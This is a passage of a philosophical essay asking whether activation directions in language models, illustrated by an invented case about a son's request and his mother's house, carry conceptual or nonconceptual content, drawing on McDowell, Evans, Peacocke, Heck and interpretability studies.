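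### Which conditions a language model could meet

A language model easily meets the demand that no explicit rule guide its responses, but so does a network that sorts photographs of cats. McDowell's demand that perceiving a requirement should move the subject to act is more informative. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz's text-prediction model does not meet it, because the moral framing was readable but had no effect on the verdict. Nagase describes a comparable case in which information is present but not salient. People wearing goggles that swap left and right still receive colours and shapes, but at first they can't single out the features that matter for what they are doing.

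Critics also find McDowell's claim about motivation the hardest part of his view to believe. Cadilha (2019), in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, objects that it turns every moral failing into a failure to see. Someone who finds a wallet may know that she ought to return it and still keep it. McDowell, following Aristotle, replies that a contrary desire has clouded her view, so she doesn't see quite what the virtuous person sees. This reply may be impossible to refute, because he can say that any perception that fails to produce the right action was clouded.

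With a model, researchers could at least distinguish two versions of the failure. Suppose the son insists that he wants only a cheerful note and no questions, and the model complies. If the activation still lies as far along the direction as before, the son's demand has outweighed whatever the activation represents. If the activation has moved back, the demand has interfered with the representation itself, which is closer to clouding. Neither result would show that the model had a moral perception, but the first would count against the view that this state alone explained the careful reply.

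McDowell also says that a kind person's reason can't include an extra incentive, such as a good reputation. Developers often train models to produce replies that human raters prefer, which may look like such an incentive, but the way a model acquired a response doesn't settle what it is now responding to. Parents praise children for being kind, for example, and the children may grow up to care about other people rather than the praise. The direction fails McDowell's condition if it represents the chance of a poor rating, but the ratings in the model's history need not disqualify it if it represents the mother's position.

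Whether a model has had the right upbringing is harder to judge. It has learned from an enormous record of people explaining, blaming and excusing one another. McDowell, however, means the maturing of a living creature, whose feelings change along with its judgments. A model has mostly read about the interests and feelings that lead people to use words in the same way. The models in which moral value distorted judgments of grammar show that training on human text doesn't guarantee that a model will judge similarity as people do. But if feelings matter only because they keep people's judgments in agreement, a model whose judgments agreed with people's without them would be a reason to relax the condition.

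Cadilha objects that McDowell gives no external test for whether someone sees a situation rightly, and that having the right upbringing therefore seems to be a matter of luck. McDowell accepts that there is no such test and recommends humility, since selfish fantasy easily distorts what people see. Without such a test, people who assess a model's moral perception have to rely on their own, and may mistake the model's agreement with them for insight.

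### The house case for McDowell

The direction in the house case is more likely to have conceptual content on McDowell's view than on the strict view. It responds to the mother, the apprentice and the woman who moved abroad, and although no simple formula or existing word covers all three, on his view that doesn't rule out conceptual content. The direction also affects what the model does. The model leaves the cheerfulness out of its draft altogether instead of toning it down. One might expect this if the mother's position had silenced the request for a jolly note, but a very strong push in one direction could have the same result.

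It matters more whether the model can identify what the three cases have in common, name it, and use the name correctly in further judgments. The model would also have to do this by drawing on the same state that made its reply careful. Nothing in the case as described shows that it can, so the direction's content is at most a candidate for being conceptual.

Even if the model passed, McDowell would probably still deny that the direction is conceptual, because the model has not grown up among people for whom losing a home matters. Nagase's version treats concepts as a matter of degree, so the direction would count as conceptual to the extent that the model can connect it with its other capacities and use those connections to improve its judgment. That is the better standard for a machine because researchers can test for such connections, whereas no experiment on the model's activations could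 give it the upbringing McDowell requires.

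## The view that concepts are abilities to recombine, with or without language

Nagase's test for a skill was whether its owner can use the connections among her capacities. Other philosophers consider such connections central to having concepts, and they require neither speech nor an upbringing. Their main idea comes from Gareth Evans, who proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people build thoughts out of abilities they can reuse in other thoughts. Someone who thinks that the kettle is hot uses her abilities to think about the kettle and to think of things as hot, and she can use either ability without the other.

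### The Generality Constraint

Evans's condition is that someone who can think that a is F must have the conceptual resources to think that a is G, for every property G of which she has a conception. This wording varies only the property, but Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that Evans clearly meant the object to vary too. Evans described the thought that a is F as belonging to two series of thoughts, one that applies the same property to different objects (a is F, b is F, c is F) and one that applies different properties to the same object (a is F, a is G, a is H).

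Two objects and two properties are enough to work through the condition. Let a be the mother in the house case, b the apprentice whose master filed for the patent, F the property of being dependent, and G the property of being proud.

| | Dependent (F) | Proud (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Mother (a) | The mother is dependent | The mother is proud |
| Apprentice (b) | The apprentice is dependent | The apprentice is proud |

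Suppose someone can think that the mother is dependent and that the apprentice is proud. If she does this with four separate abilities, one for each person and one for each property, she must also be able to think that the mother is proud and that the apprentice is dependent, even if she believes neither. If she can't entertain those thoughts, she probably never had four separate abilities, only two responses that an observer described in four words. A thinker with 50 such abilities, for twenty people and thirty properties, can form 600 thoughts, whereas a creature without reusable abilities would need a separate response for each.

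A fixed response has no parts to reuse. In *On Being Simple Minded*, Carruthers uses the tick as an example of behaviour that can be explained without beliefs. A tick sits still until it detects a vapour that mammals' skin gives off, then drops from its perch, and burrows when it detects warmth. The alarm calls of vervet monkeys are more elaborate, with a different call and escape for each kind of predator. But Camp (2021) describes even this system as thin, because each representation in it is an independent unit.

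Evans's Generality Constraint doesn't mention language because it concerns how a thinker's abilities fit together, and a thinker might have those abilities without words. Evans introduced the idea by discussing how people understand sentences, but Clapp and Duhau don't think he made language a requirement for entertaining a thought.

Clapp and Duhau identify three choices that determine how hard the constraint is to meet: what counts as being able to entertain a thought, what entertaining it involves, and which recombined thoughts, and how many, a thinker must be able to entertain. A demanding reading of all three is implausible even for people, and an easy reading of all three makes the constraint almost trivial. Evans exempted nonsensical combinations, so someone who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also conceded that the constraint might be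 an ideal that human thought only approximates. That concession did little harm to his project, which was to constrain theories of human thought. But others now use the constraint to test whether a creature has concepts, and such a test must specify how much recombination is enough.

### Bees and pigeons

Peter Carruthers thinks that bees have concepts. He requires that a creature have separate states for what it believes and what it wants, and that these states have parts that determine how they interact. Much insect behaviour does not meet this requirement. The Sphex wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in, apparently to check for intruders. She repeats the whole sequence every time an experimenter moves the cricket back a few inches, and this can go on indefinitely.

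Foraging bees are more flexible. Carruthers argues that a bee must be capable of something like these two inferences:

- Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive. The bee is at the hive and wants nectar, so it flies 200 metres north.
- Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive. The bee is at the nectar and wants the hive, so it flies 200 metres south.

The same piece of information leads to opposite flights, depending on what the bee combines it with. Carruthers argues that the decision to dance has to combine what the food is with where it is, because bees don't dance even for rich nectar if it is too far away. This is his answer to the objection that a bee could sample another bee's nectar and fly where that bee's dance points, without any state that connects the nectar with the place. He credits bees with perhaps a few dozen types of desire and a few thousand types of belief. In *Invertebrate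 concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (2012), he argues that the well-motivated versions of the constraint support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. Bees do seem to recombine, though over a narrow range of places and substances, and some philosophers deny that this is enough for having concepts.

Elisabeth Camp treats having concepts as a matter of degree. In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), she argues that a thinker must also be able to entertain many of the thoughts her abilities could form, even when she isn't directly encountering what they are about. For instance, a person can think about a leopard when none is present in order to plan a safer route home. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, similarly stresses that people use concepts to work out what to do when nothing in front of them prompts it. Speech makes this kind of thinking easy, and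 planning without speech might too.

Camp's condition needs some adjusting for a language model, which computes nothing until it receives an input. If any input counted as the stimulus, no model could meet the condition. A useful version would require that the state can function even when the text doesn't describe the kind of situation the state responds to.

Some states recombine only in part. Pigeons can estimate quantities, but they get worse at telling two quantities apart as the ratio between them approaches one. A pigeon might therefore register that 38 pecks are fewer than 50 and that 40 are fewer than 50, but not that 38 are fewer than 40, even though that thought would use only abilities it had already shown. Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, concludes from evidence in cognitive science that certain states fail the Generality Constraint, and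 so have nonconceptual content, even though they are cognitive rather than perceptual. He adds that whether a state's content is conceptual is largely an empirical question about the structure of the underlying neural representations. If he is right, the corresponding question about a model depends largely on the structure of its activations.

Gray (2014), in *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, replies that the pigeon may have rougher concepts, such as 38ish, 40ish and 50ish. If each covers a blurred range, 38ish isn't less than 40ish, and the pigeon isn't missing a thought it should be able to have. The reply works only if the concepts are blurred. If each were centred on an exact number, 37ish would be less than 38ish, and the pigeon would again be missing such a thought.

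Gray's reply shows how much a direction's success on a test of recombination can depend on its label. A direction labelled "exploitation" might fail because it doesn't combine with landlords and employers, but the same direction might pass if labelled "taking advantage of a relative". Researchers could make almost any direction pass by choosing the label after seeing the failures, so they should choose it before testing.

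### Meaning as a state's role

The ability to recombine gives a state the form of a concept but doesn't determine which concept it is. On conceptual-role accounts, the state's relations to other states determine that. A state means "bachelor" partly because it leads to the states for "man" and "unmarried" and conflicts with the state for "husband". Brandom also explains meaning by inference, but he treats inferences as commitments for which people are accountable to one another. A conceptual role can consist only of how a thinker's internal states affect each other, so a creature could have the right roles without being accountable to anyone.

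*Meaning without reference in large language models* extends this account to AI models. It argues that these models probably capture important aspects of meaning, and that researchers can find out what a model's internal states mean only by examining how they relate to one another, not from the model's architecture, training data or training objective.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave the model LLaMA3-70B descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word each one described. It gave exactly the right word about 80% of the time after one worked example and 89% after 24. They also measured how similar the model's representations of different concepts were to one another. The correlation between this pattern of similarities and the pattern after 120 examples rose from 0.80 with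 one example to 0.97 with 24. Models whose patterns were more like LLaMA3-70B's also did better on other tests of language and reasoning.

This is good evidence that a model's concepts keep their places relative to each other when the context changes. Similarity is only one of the relations that matter, though. "Husband" and "bachelor" are similar in many ways, but anyone who has both concepts knows that nobody can be both at once. The comparison across models is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that the arrangement causes the better performance.

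A full set of inferences might still fit more than one subject, just as the same diagram of lines and stops could represent the railways of two cities. For example, a wrong and a breach of manners both lead to embarrassment, apology and more care next time. To show that a direction represents the wrong rather than the breach of manners, researchers would need to find relations that hold for only one of them. If the son has wronged his mother, he may owe her the house back, but he would hardly owe her that for a tactless note.

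### Directions as concepts

Beckmann and Queloz make the most direct case that directions in activation space are something like concepts. They distinguish three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms features, which they take to be directions, that connect the many ways something can appear. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects those features in ways that match the facts, for example by linking Marie Curie to physics, or when it keeps track of changing facts. Their example of tracking changes is Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone and developed an internal record of the board. A model has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a mechanism that connects them.

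Their main example of conceptual understanding is the Golden Gate Bridge direction. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, and only the bridge produced its strongest activations. Amplifying the direction led the model to name the bridge when someone asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. Another direction in the same model responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. This direction is more like the one in the house case, because these things are alike in what people can do with them.

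However, a direction may respond to instances of a kind without supporting any inference, as Brandom's parrot responds to red things. In the answer about McDonald's, the bridge appeared in a new combination, but nobody who understood what a bridge is would conclude that it was food. The experiment shows that the direction strongly affects the output, but the direction may do little more than make the model mention the bridge.

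Beckmann and Queloz make two points that supply a reply, although they don't present them as one. The first is that a model learns to distinguish inputs only where this improves its predictions, so training ties each feature to consequences from the start. This isn't enough by itself, because training could also reward a reflex. The second, more useful point is that the components that work on each token separately can add related features once a feature is strongly active, so that "cat" brings in "mammal", "furriness" and "pointy-earedness". Beckmann and Queloz compare this to how grasping "bachelor" involves grasping its links to "man" and "unmarried".

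A link of this kind could be part of an inference or a mere association. Every cat is a mammal, but some cats are hairless. A model that understands the difference should give up "furry" but keep "mammal" when it reads that a cat has no fur. It should also move more readily from "cat" to "mammal" than from "mammal" to "cat". If its links behave like this in unfamiliar cases, the reply succeeds for those concepts. Beckmann and Queloz's first tier includes such links, but the three properties of the Golden Gate direction (sensitivity, specificity and an effect on the output) don't establish them.

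Directions also raise a problem about combination. Suppose a model represents the mother, her son, dependence and pride by the vectors m, s, d and p. If it represented a situation only by adding up whatever is present, the result would be

m + d + s + p = m + p + s + d

Adding the directions for "mother", "son", "proud" and "dependent" gives the same sum for a dependent mother and a proud son as for a proud mother and a dependent son. Adding directions therefore isn't enough for recombination in Evans's sense. The model must also represent who has which property, perhaps by storing each person's properties with the tokens for that person. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that some attention heads may help by linking properties to the objects they describe.

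### A checklist for a salience direction

These accounts differ on how much a thinker must be able to do, but together they suggest four checks for a direction that seems to mark what matters in a situation.

1. It combines with new subjects. The model can apply whatever the direction represents to people and circumstances unlike those in which researchers found it, and keeps track of who is in which position.
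2. It serves several tasks. The same information contributes to advice, a summary or a prediction, as a bee uses one location both to find nectar and to get home.
3. It works when the trigger is absent. The direction contributes when the model plans or considers a general question, and not only when it reads about a case.
4. It supports inference. Activating it makes some conclusions more likely and rules out others, and new facts can cancel those conclusions.

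The same state has to do all this, because a model may write competent essays on exploitation using other mechanisms. Experimenters can check for a shared state by removing the direction and seeing whether performance falls on every task that should depend on it. They also need to remove other directions of similar strength for comparison, since general damage to the model could also lower performance.

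A direction can pass to different degrees. One that combined with any family member, but with nobody outside the family, would resemble the bee's beliefs about food and places. Camp's approach would let researchers call it somewhat conceptual without having to decide how many failures to combine would stop it from counting as a concept.

### What the house-case direction would have to do

On this view it doesn't matter that English has no word for what the direction in the house case responds to. The direction already responds to three different stories and affects how the model answers the son, which is a promising start on the first check. But in all three stories, someone relies on another person who then takes advantage of it. A harder test would swap the roles, so that the mother persuades her son to sign over his flat and then evicts him. The direction should respond again, and the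 model's answer should now express concern for the son. If it still expressed concern for the mother, the direction would probably be responding to old people and houses.

To pass the test for range of tasks, the direction would have to help when the model summarises the son's message for a social worker or predicts how his sister will take the news. If experimenters removed the direction and the model's summary then left out the transfer of the house but kept less important details, that would be good evidence that the direction helps with summarising.

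To test whether the model uses the betrayal direction without the trigger, researchers could ask it what a notary should check before an elderly client gives away her home. That request describes no betrayal. If the direction contributes to the advice that the notary should speak to the client alone, the model is using it to reason about a wrong that might never happen.

If the son explains that the move was his mother's idea, the model should no longer infer that he may have wronged her, but it might still infer that she is sad about leaving. It should also treat her trust in him as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of wrong.

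The invented case does not settle this last check. Adding the direction makes the model's replies more careful, but an instruction to be careful could do the same. If the direction represents a wrong, adding it should sometimes have more specific effects, such as making the model ask who is relying on whom and what they stand to lose.

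## The view that such states have only nonconceptual content

A direction that failed those checks might still represent something. Someone at a kerb sees how far away a lorry is, without estimating the distance in metres, and steps back before it reaches them. Defenders of nonconceptual content think much of perception represents the world in this way, without relying on the perceiver's concepts. If they are right, the direction in the house case could represent the mother's situation as calling for care without being a concept of exploitation or anything else.

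### Information that feeds thought

The idea comes from Evans, who held that the senses, including the sense of one's own body, supply nonconceptual information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this information starts out unconscious and becomes conscious when it serves as input to a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons.

On Evans's account, a direction in a middle layer could play this role only if something later in the model counts as thinking. Others have asked whether a creature with no concepts at all could have nonconceptual content. Christopher Peacocke at first said no. He argued that a creature can represent places only if it keeps track of its own position among them, which requires at least a rudimentary concept of itself. José Luis Bermúdez replied that a creature could keep track of its position without any such concept, and Peacocke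 eventually agreed. So even if Davidson is right that a model trained only on text has no concepts, its states may still represent something.

### More shades than words

Evans doubted that people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. Suppose someone looks at two chips of very similar reds, which a colour scientist calls red-27 and red-29. She sees that they differ, but the only concept she has for either is "red". The argument from fineness of grain runs:

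1. She can see the difference between the two shades, so her experiences of them differ in content.
2. She has no concept that applies to one shade and not to the other.
3. So she can have an experience with a certain content while lacking the concepts needed to specify it.

McDowell rejects the second step. The viewer may lack a name for the shade, but she can look at the chip and think "that shade", and this concept is exactly as fine-grained as her experience. Peacocke objected that a person can see a shade without having the general concept of a shade. *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content* (Bermúdez and Cahen 2024) records that McDowell then changed the formula to "coloured thus". McDowell also requires that the ability to think this way outlast the experience, if only briefly. He doubts that the viewer would be using a concept at all if she could think "coloured thus" only while looking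 at the chip.

His critics use this requirement against him. Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, imagines a subject who can always tell two similar greens apart when they are side by side. An experimenter then shows her one of them ten times and asks whether it is the one that was on the left. She says yes five times and no five times. She saw the difference between the greens but can't recognise either afterwards, so by McDowell's standard she lacks the concept. Kelly thinks such cases are common. For example, someone who chooses between two paint chips and then drops them may be unable to say which one they preferred.

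McDowell's defenders could give up the memory requirement, and Philippe Chuard has argued that demonstrative concepts don't need it. Kelly thinks there is an independent reason to keep it. If a person looks at a triangle and can't consistently say whether it is the shape she saw a moment ago, he thinks she doesn't know which shape she means by "that shape". He is less sure how to answer another reply, that someone who sees shades of green has only one experience, of a difference between them, and can think of it as "that difference".

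Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, offers an objection that would hold even if people remembered colours perfectly. The first time someone sees a shade, she sees it in full detail, though she can't yet recognise it. She can think "that shade" only because she already sees the shade in a particular way, so the thought can't give her experience its content. Bill Brewer, who defends a view close to McDowell's, answers that neither the experience nor the thought comes first, because seeing the shade consists in having a content that includes "that shade".

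Brewer's answer avoids the circularity, but it makes learning harder to explain. A child learns what a pyramid is by looking at pyramids. If she needed the concept to see them as pyramid-shaped, she would have to have it before she could learn it this way. Brewer could say that she first sees them as "shaped thus" and learns the general concept from that. But "shaped thus" adds so little to pointing at how the thing looks that Peacocke's description seems more natural.

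### Specifying content without the subject's concepts

The term "nonconceptual" is purely negative, but Peacocke gives a positive account of such content, which he calls scenario content. His account starts from the perceiver's body and the directions around it. For each point the perceiver can distinguish from its neighbours, the theorist specifies whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. The content consists of all the ways of filling the surrounding space that fit this specification.

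In a much simplified version, a woman faces a dark door in a pale wall, and the theorist records only the nearest surface in three directions.

| Direction from her | Distance of nearest surface | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 1.95 to 2.05 metres | dark |
| 30 degrees to the left | 2.25 to 2.35 metres | pale |
| 30 degrees to the right | 2.25 to 2.35 metres | pale |

If f is a way of filling the space and R(d) is the range of values in the table for direction d, the content is the set

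C = {f : f(d) lies in R(d) for every direction d}

Her experience is accurate if the actual arrangement of surfaces belongs to C, and inaccurate if the "door" is really a large painting four metres away. Metres and degrees are the theorist's units. The woman sees a definite distance, but she doesn't see it in metres rather than in feet.

Scenario content doesn't distinguish between seeing a square tile standing on one corner as a tilted square and seeing it as an upright diamond, since every surface is in the same place either way. Peacocke therefore adds a second layer of content, which covers such things as whether the tile looks symmetrical about lines through its sides or through its corners. The viewer doesn't need the concept of symmetry to see it in either way. Similarly, he argues that a listener who knows no music theory can hear the same two piano notes as either of two intervals,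 depending on the key she hears them in. Michael Tye explains the difference in how the tile looks without appealing to such ways of seeing. He thinks the viewer just sees a further property of the tile, that it is tilted or that it is upright.

Moral salience resembles the second layer more than the first. Two people could agree on every fact in the son's message and still differ over whether they see a family sorting out its housing or a woman losing her home.

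### What people share with animals

A dog and its owner both see a tree in their path and walk around it, using similar eyes and, in some respects, similar brains. If the dog has no concepts, but its perception shares some content with its owner's, then some of the content of the owner's perception is nonconceptual too. Peacocke now regards this as the most important reason to think that human perception has nonconceptual content.

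McDowell accepts that dogs perceive things, but he thinks a dog has only an analogue of its owner's experience. Peacocke finds this hard to believe, though he agrees with McDowell that thinking of something as being there however it looks requires concepts. An animal may see that three stones are in a line. A child who lays a stick along the stones to check also understands that there are other ways to find out, and so thinks of the line in this way.

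The argument assumes that dogs lack concepts, but whether that is true depends on what a concept is. Kaufmann argues that chimpanzees in the Taï Forest plan their group hunts. Before a hunt, one chimpanzee might anticipate driving the prey towards another. Kaufmann calls these plans nonconceptual because she thinks conceptual thought and language depend on each other. Carruthers, who thinks bees have concepts, would presumably call the same plans conceptual. Studies of animals are therefore better evidence for representation without language than for representation without concepts. They are even weaker evidence for claims about models, which don't have eyes like a dog's or share an evolutionary history with dogs.

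### Where the two sides talk past each other

Richard Heck's distinction between states and contents explains why the debate over shades hasn't settled more. The blog post *Yes, We Can* reports the common criticism that the arguments from fineness of grain and from animals support at most the claim about states, not the claim that perceptions and beliefs differ in content. McDowell's main argument, about reasons for belief, concerns content. So someone who cites red-27 and someone who replies that perceptions must justify beliefs may both be right. A person might see red-27 without having a concept of it, and the content of her perception might still be something she could believe.

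McDowell's appeal to demonstrative concepts such as "that shade" has a similar limit. If it works, it shows that a person has a concept for everything she sees, but his view also requires that she couldn't have seen those things without the concepts.

Heck (2007), in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, argues that the contents differ because beliefs can be combined in ways that maps cannot. Any belief can be negated, and any two can be joined with "or". But no map is the negation of a Boston resident's mental map of the city, and no map represents that either hers or her neighbour's is right. If she learns that a café is not where she thought, moving one marker changes its relation to many other places at once, whereas a list of beliefs would need many separate corrections. Heck concludes that the content of the map is a spatial arrangement, with no parts that work like subject and predicate.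 Schwartz and Fresco (2025), in *Mapping content*, also argue that cognitive maps are nonconceptual.

Heck suspects that vision is similar. The sky and the sea each look some exact shade, and Heck doubts that the two experiences share any element that means "blue". On this account, people group the shades only afterwards, when they apply the concept. Heck stresses that this is an empirical question. Duhau (2009), in *Conceptuality and Generality*, disputes Heck's argument, which relies on the claim that beliefs satisfy the Generality Constraint and perceptions don't. Even so, Heck's approach is more useful for models, because researchers can test how a model's states combine without first deciding whether it has experiences or what they are like.

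### A graded direction

In the house case, an activation's distance along the direction might represent how much care a situation calls for, much as vision represents how far away a lorry is. This representation would have no units, since the model needn't have a scale on which the son's request scores 3.1. It might also be more fine-grained than the model's vocabulary, if the difference between 3.1 and 3.3 slightly changed the reply while the model would call both cases "rather worrying". Some philosophers treat emotions as nonconceptual representations of value. A small child's fear might represent a growling dog as dangerous before the child has a concept of danger.

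Being graded doesn't rule out being a concept. Every activation in the network is made up of graded numbers, including those that produce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". If gradation ruled out concepts, it would rule them out everywhere in the model, and probably in brains too.

It also matters whether the number measures how much care a situation calls for or how likely it is that someone is exploiting the mother. In the second case, the state would be closer to an ordinary judgment that a person holds with more or less confidence.

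Philosophers often say that perception is analog and thought is digital. In Fred Dretske's influential definition, a representation carries a piece of information in digital form if it carries nothing more specific about its object, and in analog form if it does. The sentence "The cup is yellow" carries its information in digital form, but a photograph can't show that the cup is yellow without also showing its shape and exact shade. By this definition, a whole activation that carries many details about the mother is analog, but a direction that carried only a level of care would be digital, even if the level varied continuously rather than in steps.

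Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, propose that a representation's format depends on which computations it can undergo. On that account, researchers would have to look at how the rest of the network uses the numbers. If the reply stayed jolly up to some value and became careful above it, the direction would work as a switch, even if its values varied smoothly. If every small increase made the reply slightly more careful, it would work more like a dial.

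A state that varies by degree, as a dial does, could still be part of a concept. A magistrate, for example, has a concept of how serious an offence is and uses it to compare a burglary with a fraud. Conversely, a digital photograph consists of discrete numbers, but that doesn't make its content conceptual. Beck's pigeons are better evidence, because they apparently couldn't make a certain comparison, and that counted against their having concepts. Gradation gives researchers a reason to look for similar gaps in a model, such as an inability to say which of two nearly equal cases is more serious. If they find no gaps, the gradation itself is only weak evidence that the content is nonconceptual.

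Kelly's argument from memory may not apply to models either. Within a conversation, attention heads can use what the model computed for earlier tokens, so a model might compare a new case with an earlier one more exactly than a person compares a new shade of green with a remembered one. Experiments would have to show whether models do this.

### Giving a reason

McDowell objects that a nonconceptual experience could cause a belief but couldn't give someone a reason to hold it, just as a blow to the head might cause someone to believe that a lorry is coming without giving her a reason to believe it. Bengson, Grube and Korman (2011), in *A New Framework for Conceptualism*, identify two requirements behind this argument. An experience must be able to justify beliefs, and the person must grasp its content. Conceptualists argue that the first requires experiences to have the same kind of content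 as beliefs, and that the second requires the person to have a concept for everything the experience represents.

Peacocke replies that someone who sees the tile as symmetrical about lines through its corners has a reason to judge that it is a diamond, because having the concept of a diamond partly consists in being ready to make that judgment when something looks that way. She can also reflect on her reason by asking, "Does its looking that way show that it's a diamond?" The phrase "that way" expresses a concept, but what it refers to doesn't have to be one, just as a person can think about a pain without the pain being a thought.

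This answers McDowell's complaint that people couldn't examine such reasons. *Introducing Modest Nonconceptualism* instead relies on the fact that an experience and a belief can represent the same state of affairs, such as the cup's being yellow.

Peacocke's reply is harder to apply to the house case. He requires an explanation of why the judgment is true whenever the experience is accurate. For the tile, the explanation is geometrical. But a situation can call for great care even when nobody is being exploited, as when a user has just lost a child. An accurate reading on a scale of care could therefore justify proceeding carefully, but not the conclusion that the son is taking advantage of his mother.

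Peacocke also relies on the experience being conscious. Nobody has established that models have conscious experiences, and much of what a model computes apparently never reaches the small part that Gurnee and colleagues think the model can report. Without consciousness, the direction seems more like the zero-crossings in early vision than like the way a tile looks. McDowell says states of this kind have only "as if" content. Cognitive scientists routinely treat them as real representations, which is a good reason to reject his claim but doesn't show that such a state gives the model a reason.

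An experiment could at least test whether the direction merely causes the model's caution or acts more like a reason for it. Someone who has been staring at a waterfall may see the rock beside it as both moving and staying where it is, but she doesn't jump out of its way because she knows it is still. Suppose the son explains that his mother chose the move herself. If the activation stayed high but the model now wrote the cheerful note, later parts of the model would be discounting a misleading signal, much as the viewer discounts the rock's apparent motion. If the model stayed just as cautious whatever it was told, the direction would merely be pushing the output.

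### The house transfer as something perceived

Defenders of nonconceptual content can say that the direction represents the mother's situation as calling for care, and that this representation is inaccurate if she planned the move. The model's ability to define "exploitation" doesn't count against this view, as long as the model can be in this state without exercising that concept.

The view is plausible as a claim about the state, if the direction represents anything at all, but less plausible as a claim about the state's content. Heck doubts that seeing the sky and seeing the sea share an element that means "blue", but the cases of the mother, the apprentice and the woman who moved abroad do share an element, the direction itself. If the direction also combined freely with new people and reversed roles, little would distinguish it from a concept. "Nonconceptual" would be the better description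 if it worked only for a narrow range of cases.

A level of care could explain why the model leaves out the cheerfulness, but not why it asks whether the mother knows and where she will live. To ask those questions, the model must also represent who is moving whom, and out of what.

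## Whether an activation represents anything moral at all

The four views disagree about what kind of content the direction in the house case has, but they all assume that it represents something, correctly or incorrectly. That assumption may be false. The position of a tap affects how much water comes out, and a plumber can judge the flow from it, but the tap doesn't represent anything. If the direction is like the tap, it has no content, so there is no point in asking whether its content is conceptual.

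### What could give an activation its content

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what would make a vector in a model represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The simplest answer is correlation: a state represents whatever it carries information about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures this as mutual information,

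I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. If half the stories in a set involve a betrayal, the uncertainty about any one story is one bit. An activation that always settled the question would carry the whole bit, and one that matched the facts in 90% of stories would carry about half of it.

This account makes representation far too common. The measure is symmetrical, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. The house-case direction would represent betrayal, but also title deeds, regret and anything else that tends to accompany betrayal in writing, which is the disjunction problem again. A text-trained model is also further removed from the world. Its states may correlate with the word "coconut", but as Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground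 real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, people often write about coconuts that are absent, past or fictional.

The usual solution to the disjunction problem ties a state's content to its function, which in a language model would come from training. Williams, who adapts Nicholas Shea's version of this account, argues that different stages of training supply different functions. The first stage rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the result is true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people kept writing "Warsaw" for a while, a model that also wrote "Warsaw" would be predicting well, but its answer would be false. In later training on human preferences, raters choose between replies partly by what the replies mean, so success can depend on more than word statistics.

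If this is right, the house-case direction in a model trained only to predict text would at most track what people tend to write after messages like the son's. If raters then rewarded replies that took care of the mother, the same direction could acquire the function of tracking her position, or perhaps what raters like. Its content could change even if the numbers hardly did. Defenders of the account accept such consequences. Landau and Keren discuss Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a man that lightning creates in a swamp. Swampman has no history, and Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content until he starts learning from feedback.

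A map, by contrast, seems to represent a city because distances on the paper mirror distances on the ground. Relations between activations could mirror relations between things in the same way. Williams describes work by Abdou and colleagues on BERT and two other early language models. These models arranged colour words in a way that modestly but significantly matched how similar the colours are.

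Such matches can easily arise by chance, however. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might mirror distances between asteroids. Williams therefore adds two requirements: later processing must be sensitive to the relations, and the model must succeed because the relations match their target. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that attention heads help meet the first requirement because they compute relations between activations, an operation that older recurrent networks lacked. Some experimental evidence also comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that a vector that took a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" could also take it from "China" to "Beijing", although adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

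It is harder to show that a model succeeds because its states match the world. People's use of colour words already mirrors the colours, so a model might succeed just by matching the words. Researchers can at least compare the model's colour states with measurements that don't depend on anyone's vocabulary. Nobody has such measurements for wrongness, so researchers can only compare a model's moral geometry with what people say or judge.

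### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and hold that the meaning comes from the researchers. They choose the stories, sort them into moral and neutral, find the layer where the two groups differ most and name the difference. On this view, the model only multiplies numbers. Williams and colleagues describe a problem with sparse autoencoders that supports the sceptic. The same network yields more or fewer features depending on which settings the experimenters use, and they have no principled way to choose between the results. But Williams and colleagues think different ways of dividing up a network can suit different purposes, as biologists may study either cells or whole organs, so they don't draw a sceptical conclusion.

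Accidental matches also become more likely as models grow. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and target properties increases with scale. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many previously reported similarities between models disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

Sceptics can draw on a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of the islanders. It has no way of connecting the signal "coconut" with coconuts, so it seems not to know what the messages mean. Similarly, the house-case direction might connect one kind of message with one kind of reply without representing anything about a mother.

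Some sceptics go further and compare a language model to an enormous look-up table that pairs inputs with memorised outputs. Yetman cites two experiments against this comparison. In one, researchers trained Othello-GPT on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, and its moves in ordinary games were still legal 99.98% of the time. In the other, Patel and Pavlick gave a model 60 pairs of colour codes and names, then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they scrambled the pairs. They then rotated the whole colour space, which made every pairing new but kept the relations between colours the same, and the model scored 36%.

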